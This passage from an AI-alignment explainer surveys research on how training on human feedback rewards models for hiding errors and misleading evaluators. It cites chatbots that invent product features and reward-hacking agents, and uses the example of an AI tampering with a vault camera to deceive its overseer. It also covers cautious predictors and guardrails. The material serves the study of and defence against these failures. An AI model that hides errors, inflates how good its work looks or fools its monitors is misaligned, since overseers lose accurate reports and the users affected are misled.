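
Hiding errors makes the assistant's work worse on average but makes it look better to the person, whose average overestimation error is 1.5. Training on the person's feedback therefore produces an assistant that hides errors.

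Lang and colleagues don't discuss adding a penalty to a separate rating, but with their numbers, it could do harm even if the agent's own rating were perfect. Let A(x) be the true value and H(x) the value as the person sees it, with τ = 0 and λ = 2. A visible failure has H(x) = −4 and loses 8 points, while a hidden one has H(x) = −2 and loses 4. Since failures happen half the time, the average reward is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 for showing errors and 3.0 − 2 = 1.0 for hiding them. The agent would show its errors without the penalty, but it hides them if λ is above 0.5.

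Ordinary training on feedback stops rewarding the assistant for hiding errors once the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six. But suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. In another version of the example, the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. The person, however, is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver conceals a failure, so they value stopping at −4.4. Training therefore produces an assistant that tries to install CUDA and leaves any errors visible, which is worth −2.5 on average.

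Lang and colleagues call this second result overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, and the first deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by increasing the overestimation error. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if training on feedback leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal and if the feedback doesn't favour the truly optimal policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It covers training on feedback alone, so it doesn't show how often a penalty combined with a separate rating would go wrong.

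### Experiments on misleading people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in real people. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters, small and old by today's standards, on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer; in the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar answers or on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

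The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Each person had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training the model raised the share of outputs people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

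| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programming result is especially relevant to a human simulator because the two-test reward predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as a second person would have. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another.

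Later work has weakened the results for the reading questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

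Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference reward, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other version of the question task or the programming experiment. They did find that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited information.

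The figures for the reading questions are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, though they are better evidence of what can happen when the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check the one it gives. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but in their corrected experiment the model gained more by being right than by misleading.

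*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found this problem when a chatbot advised shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed to meet their requirement, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the chatbot straight after each conversation. As the chatbot was trained on those ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution, when none did.

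Real people reacted much as the simulated shopper had. In a study with 200 participants, those who used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation. The average fell to 2.65 after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Average utility was −0.16. A perfect simulation of these participants' judgement at the end of the conversation would have predicted few objections.

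### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret the evaluator's ratings differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, mistaking this for a grasp. Developers who knew about the mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people like grasping, and reward only real grasps.

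Lang and Forré describe an output by its features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Let vᵢ be the value a person places on feature i, tᵢ how far the feature is really present, and bᵢ how far the person believes it is. Then

true value = Σ vᵢtᵢ, and the person's rating = Σ vᵢbᵢ.

If developers know each bᵢ, they can infer the values vᵢ from the ratings and then apply those values to what is really there.

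In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator overlooks a vulnerability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator gives 2 points for valid code and deducts 10 for a vulnerability. A valid program with an unnoticed vulnerability gets a rating of 2, although its true value is −8. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. But if the evaluator notices one in another valid program and rates that program −8, developers can infer that a vulnerability deducts 10 points and correct the first program's rating to −8.

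The person therefore only has to notice each kind of harm some of the time. The SmartVault seems to meet this condition, because people can see from obvious thefts that they dislike losing the diamond, and they don't have to understand the transistor attack to dislike its result. It is harder to find tᵢ, which here is whether the diamond has really gone. A direct translator would supply that, so the proposal still depends on getting the AI's knowledge into a form that developers can use.

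Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model, because other research has found that such models often represent human concepts in a form that a simple linear formula can extract. They would also need a version of the model with the evaluator's blind spots. If the imitation detected a vulnerability that the evaluator had missed, it would infer from the rating of 2 that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities. A suitable version might be one prompted to think like a typical evaluator or saved from an earlier stage of training. Lang and Forré describe this part as speculative, and their paper is purely theoretical.

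Lang and colleagues had earlier tested a version of the idea on simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training didn't find the best policy in any of four cases, while training that accounted for those beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best. The fourth case was the example in the table above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so training can't learn from the feedback that the person would value the two differently.

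### Judging after simulated consequences

Another reply is to give the evaluator more information without changing how they judge. Liang and colleagues do this with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model simulates what the shopper does and the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper wanted. The evaluator sees the result before giving a rating. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising the shopper's hopes, because what it says about a product doesn't change the simulated result of buying it. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by persuading the evaluator to believe them.

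Half of the study's 200 participants used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. "Regret" is the share of buyers who chose to return their purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
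| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally straight after the conversation, although one gave much worse advice. A human simulator that predicts these immediate verdicts would therefore have barely distinguished the chatbots, but one that predicts participants' verdicts once they know the result would have told them apart.

The method worked because the result was a simple fact. The experiment had a list of each product's features, so it was easy to check whether a television had 8K resolution. In the SmartVault, the owner already judges simulated consequences, since the predicted video shows what will happen after the AI acts. But the video shows only what the camera would record, and the AI's plan may include tampering with the camera.

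Running the simulation for longer would catch some tricks. If it continued until the owner took the diamond to a jeweller, the jeweller would spot a fake, unless the thief had prepared for that too. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that simple simulations may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Developers would also have to show the results to someone the plan hasn't affected, or the AI would again be rewarded for brainwashing the evaluator.

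### What a perfect simulator still catches

A human simulator can still catch harm that people can see. An agent's own rating often stays high despite such harm because it measures something much narrower than a person would look at. Wen and colleagues list older examples. A boat in a racing game earned points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly, and a model trained to score well on a standard measure of summary quality wrote summaries that people could barely read. The automatic scores were high, but anybody who watched the boat or read a summary would have objected, and a simulator of that person would have predicted the objection.

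Some errors also remain visible after training that rewards outputs for convincing people. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators still rejected about 35% or 30% of the wrong answers after this training, depending on the reward, and 52% of the wrong programs. A perfect simulator of these evaluators would have rejected the same ones. The penalty might catch a larger share of errors, because it doesn't make approval the agent's main goal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

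An agent that can't raise the screen between two frames has to choose between the photograph, which now scores −5, and bolting the doors, which scores 6. It bolts the doors, so the diamond is safe because of the penalty. A more capable agent might be able to raise the screen, but with so much effort that A(x) falls to 5, so it would bolt the doors too. The penalty fails when the agent can find an undetectable theft that it rates above 6.

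## The case for building caution into the predictor

A human simulator can't be expected to reject a theft that looks normal on video, so some researchers would build a conservative predictor instead. It might reject the attack on the transistors even if nobody knew what was wrong with the plan, because nothing in its training data would show that such plans are safe.

### Conservative concepts

The examples people give an AI system usually fit many different rules. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with somebody who has a category of numbers in mind. They say that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 don't. Every rule in the table fits those seven answers.

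| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | New numbers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit | No limit, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

Ordinary learning tends to find the simplest rule, here "all odd numbers", which accepts numbers very unlike the ones the person approved. The last rule avoids wrongly accepting anything new by accepting nothing new at all. A conservative concept is a compromise, a fairly simple rule that accepts as few things as possible.

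Arbital applies the idea to an AI system that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five good burritos and five negative examples. If none of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't need to mention poison. Developers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still accept one containing ricin. If they added ricin too, it might accept radioactive iodine. The hope is that a conservative concept would spare developers from having to think of every poison. None of the five good burritos contains any, so a poisoned burrito would differ from all of them and probably fall outside the concept. The concept would still have to allow new burritos that aren't exact copies of the five.

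A commenter on the page suggests that an ordinary classifier could get the same result if a wrong approval counted 100 times as much in training as a wrong rejection. The reply is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system may not have the information it needs to work out what people meant. In the number example, the rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so counting its mistakes 100 times as much changes nothing. The extra weight helps only if the training examples include some of the harm.

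*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learns from scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept of a screwdriver might include extremely tiny ones, which could be cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest would include only the 10,000 in the scans, and the system might report that it couldn't make any more. Taylor and colleagues want something in between, but they aren't sure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept or whether such concepts form a natural category. They also find problems with the obvious ways of learning one. For example, if developers trained a critic to tell new screwdrivers from those in the scans, and trained the system to fool it, the critic might detect differences that the system can't remove, such as a slightly different shade of paint.

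A conservative rule that judged only the video wouldn't protect the SmartVault, because the screen that rises between two frames plays a film of the untouched room and the video looks typical. Arbital makes the same point with two burritos that look identical, though only one is poisoned. The concept therefore has to cover the causes of what the sensors record, as the AI understands them. Arbital extends this to plans, so a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble a burrito. By this standard, raising a screen in front of the camera is unusual, even though the resulting video looks typical.

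To apply such a rule, developers need access to the AI's own model of what is going on, as they do for a direct translator. But they may not have to translate that model into human terms. It could be enough to detect that the causes of this video are unlike the causes of the videos that people approved. The drawback is that this test could also flag dropping the diamond through a hatch, because that is unusual too.

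Arbital suggests showing unusual steps to the user instead of always ruling them out, although the user may not understand them. It also warns that a powerful search could look for loopholes in the conservative concept itself. Even a narrow concept might include a few dangerous cases, and a search for the highest-scoring plan might find them.

### Whether ordinary learning is cautious enough

Christiano doubted that developers would need a special method for this. In *To me, the most natural way* (2016), a comment on the Arbital page, his first suggestion was to give the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing.

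Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was defending conservative concepts, replied that this might not be cautious. Suppose that the good examples are fresh burritos and the bad ones are stale. The object with the highest probability might then have no trace of staleness, or be even further from stale than any real burrito. The AI might also learn how people recognise burritos and produce a strange object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is one, which is the same problem as with the human simulator.

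Three days later, in *It seems critical to distinguish* (2016), Christiano separated two situations. In one, developers hope that the AI will generalise the concept of a burrito correctly from examples, an approach he considered hopeless. In the other, "burrito" means whatever some judging process would identify as a burrito given enough time, and developers can run that process. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could use it to make things that are definitely burritos and earn a high reward. Ordinary training would teach it to be cautious, because mistakes would reduce its reward.

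Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof judge that could detect poisons unknown to its builders. He also thought that generalising cautiously from a few burritos should be much simpler than defining an ideal judge. Christiano answered that the important question was how powerful the judge had to be. If it needed to be only modestly more capable than the agent, using it would be practical. Developers might run the judge on 1% of the agent's outputs, so even if each judgement took 50 times the resources of producing an output, the judge would increase the total resources used by only 50%. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

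Christiano's objection is much weaker when the judge is an unaided person, as it is for the human simulator. If the judge can't detect a poison, caution has to come from somewhere other than the judge's verdicts.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the cases that are unambiguously positive. One way to find these cases is to keep every hypothesis that is still plausible and answer only when they all agree. This is the idea behind KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". In their example, a system that classifies pictures of tanks may not know whether its user cares about the type of tank or the brightness of the picture. When the two hypotheses give different answers for a bright picture, the system asks a person.

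A KWIK learner asks a limited number of questions and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors. But researchers have efficient methods only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one hypothesis in the set to be correct. A version that relaxes this requirement may need an enormous number of labels.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar reasoning to an agent that acts in the world. The agent has a set of models of its environment and updates the probability of each as it makes observations. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction β. For each course of action, it finds the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, then chooses the course of action for which this lowest reward is highest.

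Suppose the SmartVault's AI is choosing between two plans. If the diamond stays safe, bolting the doors is worth 0.8 and a complicated, untried sequence of actions is worth 1. Either plan is worth 0 if the thief gets the diamond. The AI has three models, whose probabilities are invented for this example.

| Model | Probability of the model | Chance of theft if the AI bolts the doors | Chance of theft with the untried sequence |
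|---|---|---|---|
| If the video looks fine, the diamond is safe | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| Untried sequences sometimes fake the video | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Untried sequences usually fake the video | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Averaged over the three models, the chance of theft with the untried sequence is 15.2%, so its expected reward is 0.848. Bolting the doors has an expected reward of 0.76, so an ordinary agent would choose the untried sequence.

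With β = 0.9, the cautious agent considers the first two models, which together have a probability of 95%. In the worse of these, the untried sequence has an expected reward of only 0.6, so the agent bolts the doors. With β = 0.96, it considers all three models, and the sequence's worst-case expected reward falls to 0.1. With β = 0.6, it considers only the first model and chooses the untried sequence.

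The models in this example make different predictions about what happens to the diamond, but they may all predict that the owner will approve. A cautious prediction of the owner's verdict would then be the same as an ordinary one, so the caution has to apply to predicting whether the plan does harm.

An agent that always assumes the worst might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent estimates what it would gain by letting the mentor choose the next action, and sometimes does so if the estimate is better than its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over a decision approaches zero.

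The mentor chooses actions and doesn't have to judge the agent's. This is useful because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster even if they would never take those actions by accident. The SmartVault's owner, for example, couldn't recognise the attack on the transistors but wouldn't carry it out by accident.

Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For any event within a chosen limit of complexity, designers can set β high enough to make the chance that the agent is the first to cause it, at any point in its lifetime, as small as they like. They don't need to know how to describe the event. The mentor may still cause the event first, after which the guarantee no longer covers it.

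The guarantee applies equally to good and bad events, so it is also a guarantee against unprecedented improvements of the same complexity. It also requires the true model of the environment to be in the agent's set of models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption very weak by including an enormous range of computable models, but then no real computer could do the calculations. They present the agent as an idealisation and hope that practical approximations would keep some of its safety.

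### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use plausible theories to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm. A guardrail could then block any action whose limit is too high, however much reward the agent expects.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to members of a committee. All the members' theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, it may outvote the correct member and approve a harmful action. If it always goes by the member who predicts the highest probability of harm, it can't underestimate the danger. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the researchers have to decide which ones are plausible enough to consider.

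Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal theories can fit even an infinite amount of observational data. Training methods that settle on one theory may therefore hide a disagreement that matters for safety.

The simpler of the two limits in Bengio and colleagues assumes that all observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's prediction. For the untried sequence in the SmartVault, the three products are

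0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.100, 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

The second theory has the largest product, so the limit is 40%. If the guardrail blocks anything above 20%, it blocks the untried sequence, even though the average prediction is only 15.2%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, the limit is never below the true probability of harm. They don't prove how many observations this takes.

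An agent that learns while acting changes what it observes, so its observations aren't independent. In this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

In the example, the second theory has about 26% (0.25/0.95) of the combined probability of the first two theories, and the third has 5% of the combined probability of all three. With α = 0.5, only the first theory remains and the limit is 1%. With α = 0.1, the second also remains and the limit is 40%. With α = 0.04, all three remain and the limit is 90%.

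Suppose designers will accept a probability δ that the limit is ever too low. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability. The proof works because the true theory produced the observations, so they are unlikely to count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its initial value.

If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and designers accept a 5% risk, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail then has to account for some theories that look very unlikely. Designers also can't check whether α is low enough, because they don't know which theory is true or how much probability they gave it.

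Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that closely resemble the direct translator and the human simulator. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the recording process will report harm. Both fit the data equally well while the recording process works, but a cautious guardrail can use both, because both very probably stay on the list if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt at tampering.

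This is an important advantage over ordinary training, which may settle on the human simulator and discard the direct translator. It depends on the records having been correct so far. Once they omit a harm, they count as evidence against the theory that predicted it, which may then drop off the list. The SmartVault's owner would therefore have to avoid labelling any episode "safe" if the diamond was secretly gone.

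Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options. Each option has ten features, and a hidden pattern determines what those features are worth. If a reward goes above a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

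With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is better than averaging. But averaging had an advantage because the agent's initial beliefs matched the way the game chose its hidden pattern, and a real system's designers couldn't count on such a match.

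The guardrails also need good estimates of how probable each theory is, which are hard to compute for anything more complicated than a small game. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to produce these estimates. That would add errors that the proofs don't cover and that an agent might learn to exploit.

### Staying close to an ordinary predictor

Developers could instead leave the predictor as it is and restrict how far the agent may depart from it. They already do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning. Training starts from a base model, which predicts text, and the reward falls as the trained model's behaviour moves away from the base model's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restriction would become unreliable for advanced agents.

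Developers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence,

KL = Σ π(a)·log₂(π(a)/b(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and b(a) is the probability that the base model gives it. If the agent always takes an action that the base model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the base model gives the action no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. A perfect model of a trusted person would therefore rule out anything the person would never do.

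In a new situation, a learned model doesn't have enough evidence to rule out every action the person would never take, so a good predictor gives some probability to those it can't rule out. The agent then faces only a limited penalty for taking one of them.

Cohen and colleagues show how small this disadvantage can be for an idealised predictor that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more probability. Any of these models can be altered by adding an instruction to maximise reward as soon as a particular event first happens. Until then, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so the data can't lower its probability relative to the original's. If the instruction makes the program 20 bits longer, the altered model's probability stays at about a millionth of the original's.

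When the event happens, the agent can start maximising reward for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about 20 bits. The length of the instruction depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the reward and the event, not on how safely people behaved in the training data. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

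This matters if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues think it often would be. They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model while keeping it close to the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, then nearly state of the art. The base model rarely ruled out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. It supports their account of how an agent can exploit a predictor's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that dangerous, reward-maximising behaviour is always simple.

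Cohen and colleagues would replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The first rule allows an action if there is a reasonable chance that the person would take it. Under the second, doubt about this is a reason not to take the action. They propose a predictor that asks for help when it is uncertain, and show that in theory this avoids the problem. Nobody can yet run the exact form of this predictor, so they couldn't test it.

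The theorem is about predicting a person's actions, while H(x) predicts their verdicts, but a similar weakness is likely if H(x) averages several models of the person. In a new situation, some of these models may predict strong approval only because no data has contradicted them. Their predictions could raise the average above τ for a plan the person would reject. Using the lowest plausible prediction instead would prevent this.

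### Can a cautious predictor label its own data?

The formal guarantees from Cohen and Hutter and from Bengio and colleagues rely on the true theory being among the candidates. Some researchers responding to the Alignment Research Center's report on the SmartVault thought it would have implausible consequences if a training method could guarantee safety from a limited set of labelled examples.

They define an automated ontology identifier as a method that finds a human concept, such as "the diamond is in the vault", within an AI system's internal calculations. Its training data come from an "easy set" of cases in which people always know the right answer. For the SmartVault, these might be plans that use only one of the vault's actuators. The method has to produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

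- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A reporter can avoid ever wrongly saying "yes" by always answering "no", or go beyond the easy set by always answering "yes". But a method that meets both requirements could extend its own training data. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" about a plan that uses two actuators. By the first requirement, this answer must be correct, so developers can add it to the easy set without asking anyone. They then train another predictor on the larger set, find a reporter that says "yes" in a further case, and add that too. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

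The researchers doubted that a small set of easy examples could contain so much information. They were especially doubtful about situations in which people would have to revise their concepts, because how people do this depends on what they value. One of them gave the example of surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original. A reporter trained on simple questions about dogs and diamonds would have to know that the same change matters for the dog but not for the diamond. The researchers argued that it couldn't avoid the problem by refusing to answer unfamiliar questions, because it would need to understand people's values to know when to refuse.

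Several commenters thought the surprising conclusion came from the assumptions. To keep the process going, developers have to find a useful predictor for each larger set of cases. This is possible only if the original examples and the training method together already contain the necessary information. One commenter objected that the researchers had defined their cases as ones with clear answers, but later expected the reporter to handle cases where the question itself was unclear. Another suggested that the reporter could solve some hard but clear cases and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner could still protect the diamond by choosing plans with clear results. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that people can ask for a strawberry that is obviously real.

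Other commenters doubted that repetition would achieve much. One imagined a reporter that handles essays of up to 100,000 characters and learns to delete a trailing space before answering. It can then handle some essays of 100,001 characters, then 100,002, and so on, improving forever without learning to understand any new essay. The researchers accepted that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a certain percentage of the remaining cases each time.

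Small errors would also accumulate. A commenter considered a vault with 20 switches, which has about a million possible states, half of them safe. If the reporter wrongly labels one state in 1,024, it will make around 512 mistakes while labelling the safe half, and later reporters will train on those wrong labels.

The researchers replied that developers could reduce errors by combining predictors. A system that outputs yes only when several reporters all do so should be safer than any one of them. If two reporters each wrongly output yes in 1% of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of cases. The researchers recognised that reporters trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, so they proposed using different sensors, such as cameras, microphones and laser scanners.

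A commenter answered with a counterexample. Each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" up to 0.5. Each reporter correctly outputs "yes" on its own random half of the cases up to 0.5, and wrongly outputs "yes" on everything between 0.50 and 0.51, which is 1% of all cases. Requiring a unanimous "yes" from ten reporters makes the answer less trustworthy, because they all make the same mistake but rarely agree on a correct "yes". All ten correctly output "yes" in only about 0.05% of cases, so about 95% of their unanimous approvals are wrong.

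The commenter added that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, since the same laws of physics apply to both. The counterexample shows that combining reporters doesn't guarantee more safety, although it may often help in practice. In the SmartVault, a camera and a microphone might fail independently if a cable comes loose, but not if a thief's plan required fooling both.

Commenters also argued that labels a system generates for itself can't add information, because an ideal learner would already have drawn every justified conclusion from the original examples. The researchers agreed that nothing could do better than such a learner. But they replied that the repeated steps might be a way of working out those conclusions, so the question was still how much information the original examples contained.

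They described their work as early-stage. They didn't find a formal proof that an automated ontology identifier is impossible, and they hadn't shown that the process would ever answer every case.

One commenter suggested a more direct argument. If two possible worlds fit all the easy examples but have different answers to some new question, a reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to answer "no" in both. The researchers objected that the same reasoning would make ordinary machine learning impossible, because a set of cat and dog pictures could always have been meant to teach the answer to some other question. But the argument depends on a guarantee of never being wrong, which ordinary machine learning doesn't offer. A predictor with that guarantee can approve something new only if its designers have already ruled out every world in which the approval would be a mistake.

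## How many harmless outputs are given up to stop a harmful one

A predictor that must never wrongly approve anything will reject nearly everything new. Developers who can tolerate some missed harms can reject less, but they have to decide how many harmless outputs they would give up to stop one harmful one. That number depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, how common harmful outputs are, and whether the human simulator detects harms that the agent does not.

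### The break-even probability

The earlier rule for unequal stakes weighed the gain from a harmless plan against the loss from a harmful one. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs k, that rule says to penalise an output when its probability of harm, p, satisfies

p > 1/(1 + k).

If k is 99, the penalty should apply to any output with more than a 1% chance of harm. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio in an example about chest X-rays, where a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia inconveniences the patient but a missed case can threaten their life.

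In practice, k varies from one output to the next. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve credit card transactions. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 15.5%, and a $10,000 transaction if it is above about 2.1%. An agent that both drafts emails and moves money would likewise need a different τ for each.

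Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One well-known example for bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank keeps the same money either way, so both refusals should have the same entry, and any lost profit should appear as a gain from lending to the good customer. Under the penalty, the loss from a false alarm is likewise the difference in value between the output the agent gives up and whatever it does instead, which is small if the second-best plan is nearly as good.

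The rule requires a probability, but H(x) is only a score, so developers have to find out how often outputs with each score are harmful and set τ at the score where that share reaches 1/(1 + k). Autor and colleagues recommend introducing the ratio at this stage, after training.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The agent's own rating rejects 80 of the harmful outputs but approves the other 20 and all 9,900 harmless ones. The human simulator rejects 70% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones, and λ is large enough that any rejection by the simulator stops the output.

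The simulator flags 297 harmless outputs. If it also catches 70% of the 20 harmful outputs that the agent approved, it stops 14 and lets 6 through. The penalty then stops 311 outputs that the agent would have gone ahead with, and only 14 of them, or 4.5%, are harmful.

This doesn't make it a bad simulator. In a test where half of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, it would flag 3,500 harmful outputs and 150 harmless ones, so 96% of its objections would be right. When harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless outputs produces more objections than the harmful outputs do.

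The same effect distorts a simulator's probabilities. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them when harm is more or less common in use than in training. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, and the simulator gives an output a 50% chance of harm. If only 100 in 10,000 outputs are harmful in use, the correct figure is 1%. Among outputs the agent has already approved, only 20 in 9,920 are harmful, so the correct figure is about 0.2%. With k = 99, the penalty should then apply only to outputs the simulator rated above 83% before the correction.

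The formula assumes that harmful outputs look the same in both settings and differ only in number. This assumption is doubtful here, because the harmful outputs that get past the agent's own rating may also be the hardest for the simulator to recognise.

Developers could raise τ to catch more harm. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 12% of harmless ones. This threshold stops 18 of the 20 harmful outputs that the agent approves, but it also flags 1,188 harmless outputs. Compared with the first threshold, it stops 4 more harmful outputs and causes 891 more false alarms, or about 223 for each extra harmful output stopped. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter threshold is worse overall than the first.

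The first threshold stops 14 of the 18 harms, with about 21 false alarms for each. The stricter threshold stops the other four as well, but adds about 220 false alarms for each of them. That is too many when k is 99, even though the stricter threshold's average over all 18 harms, 66 false alarms each, looks acceptable.

### When the agent and the simulator miss the same harms

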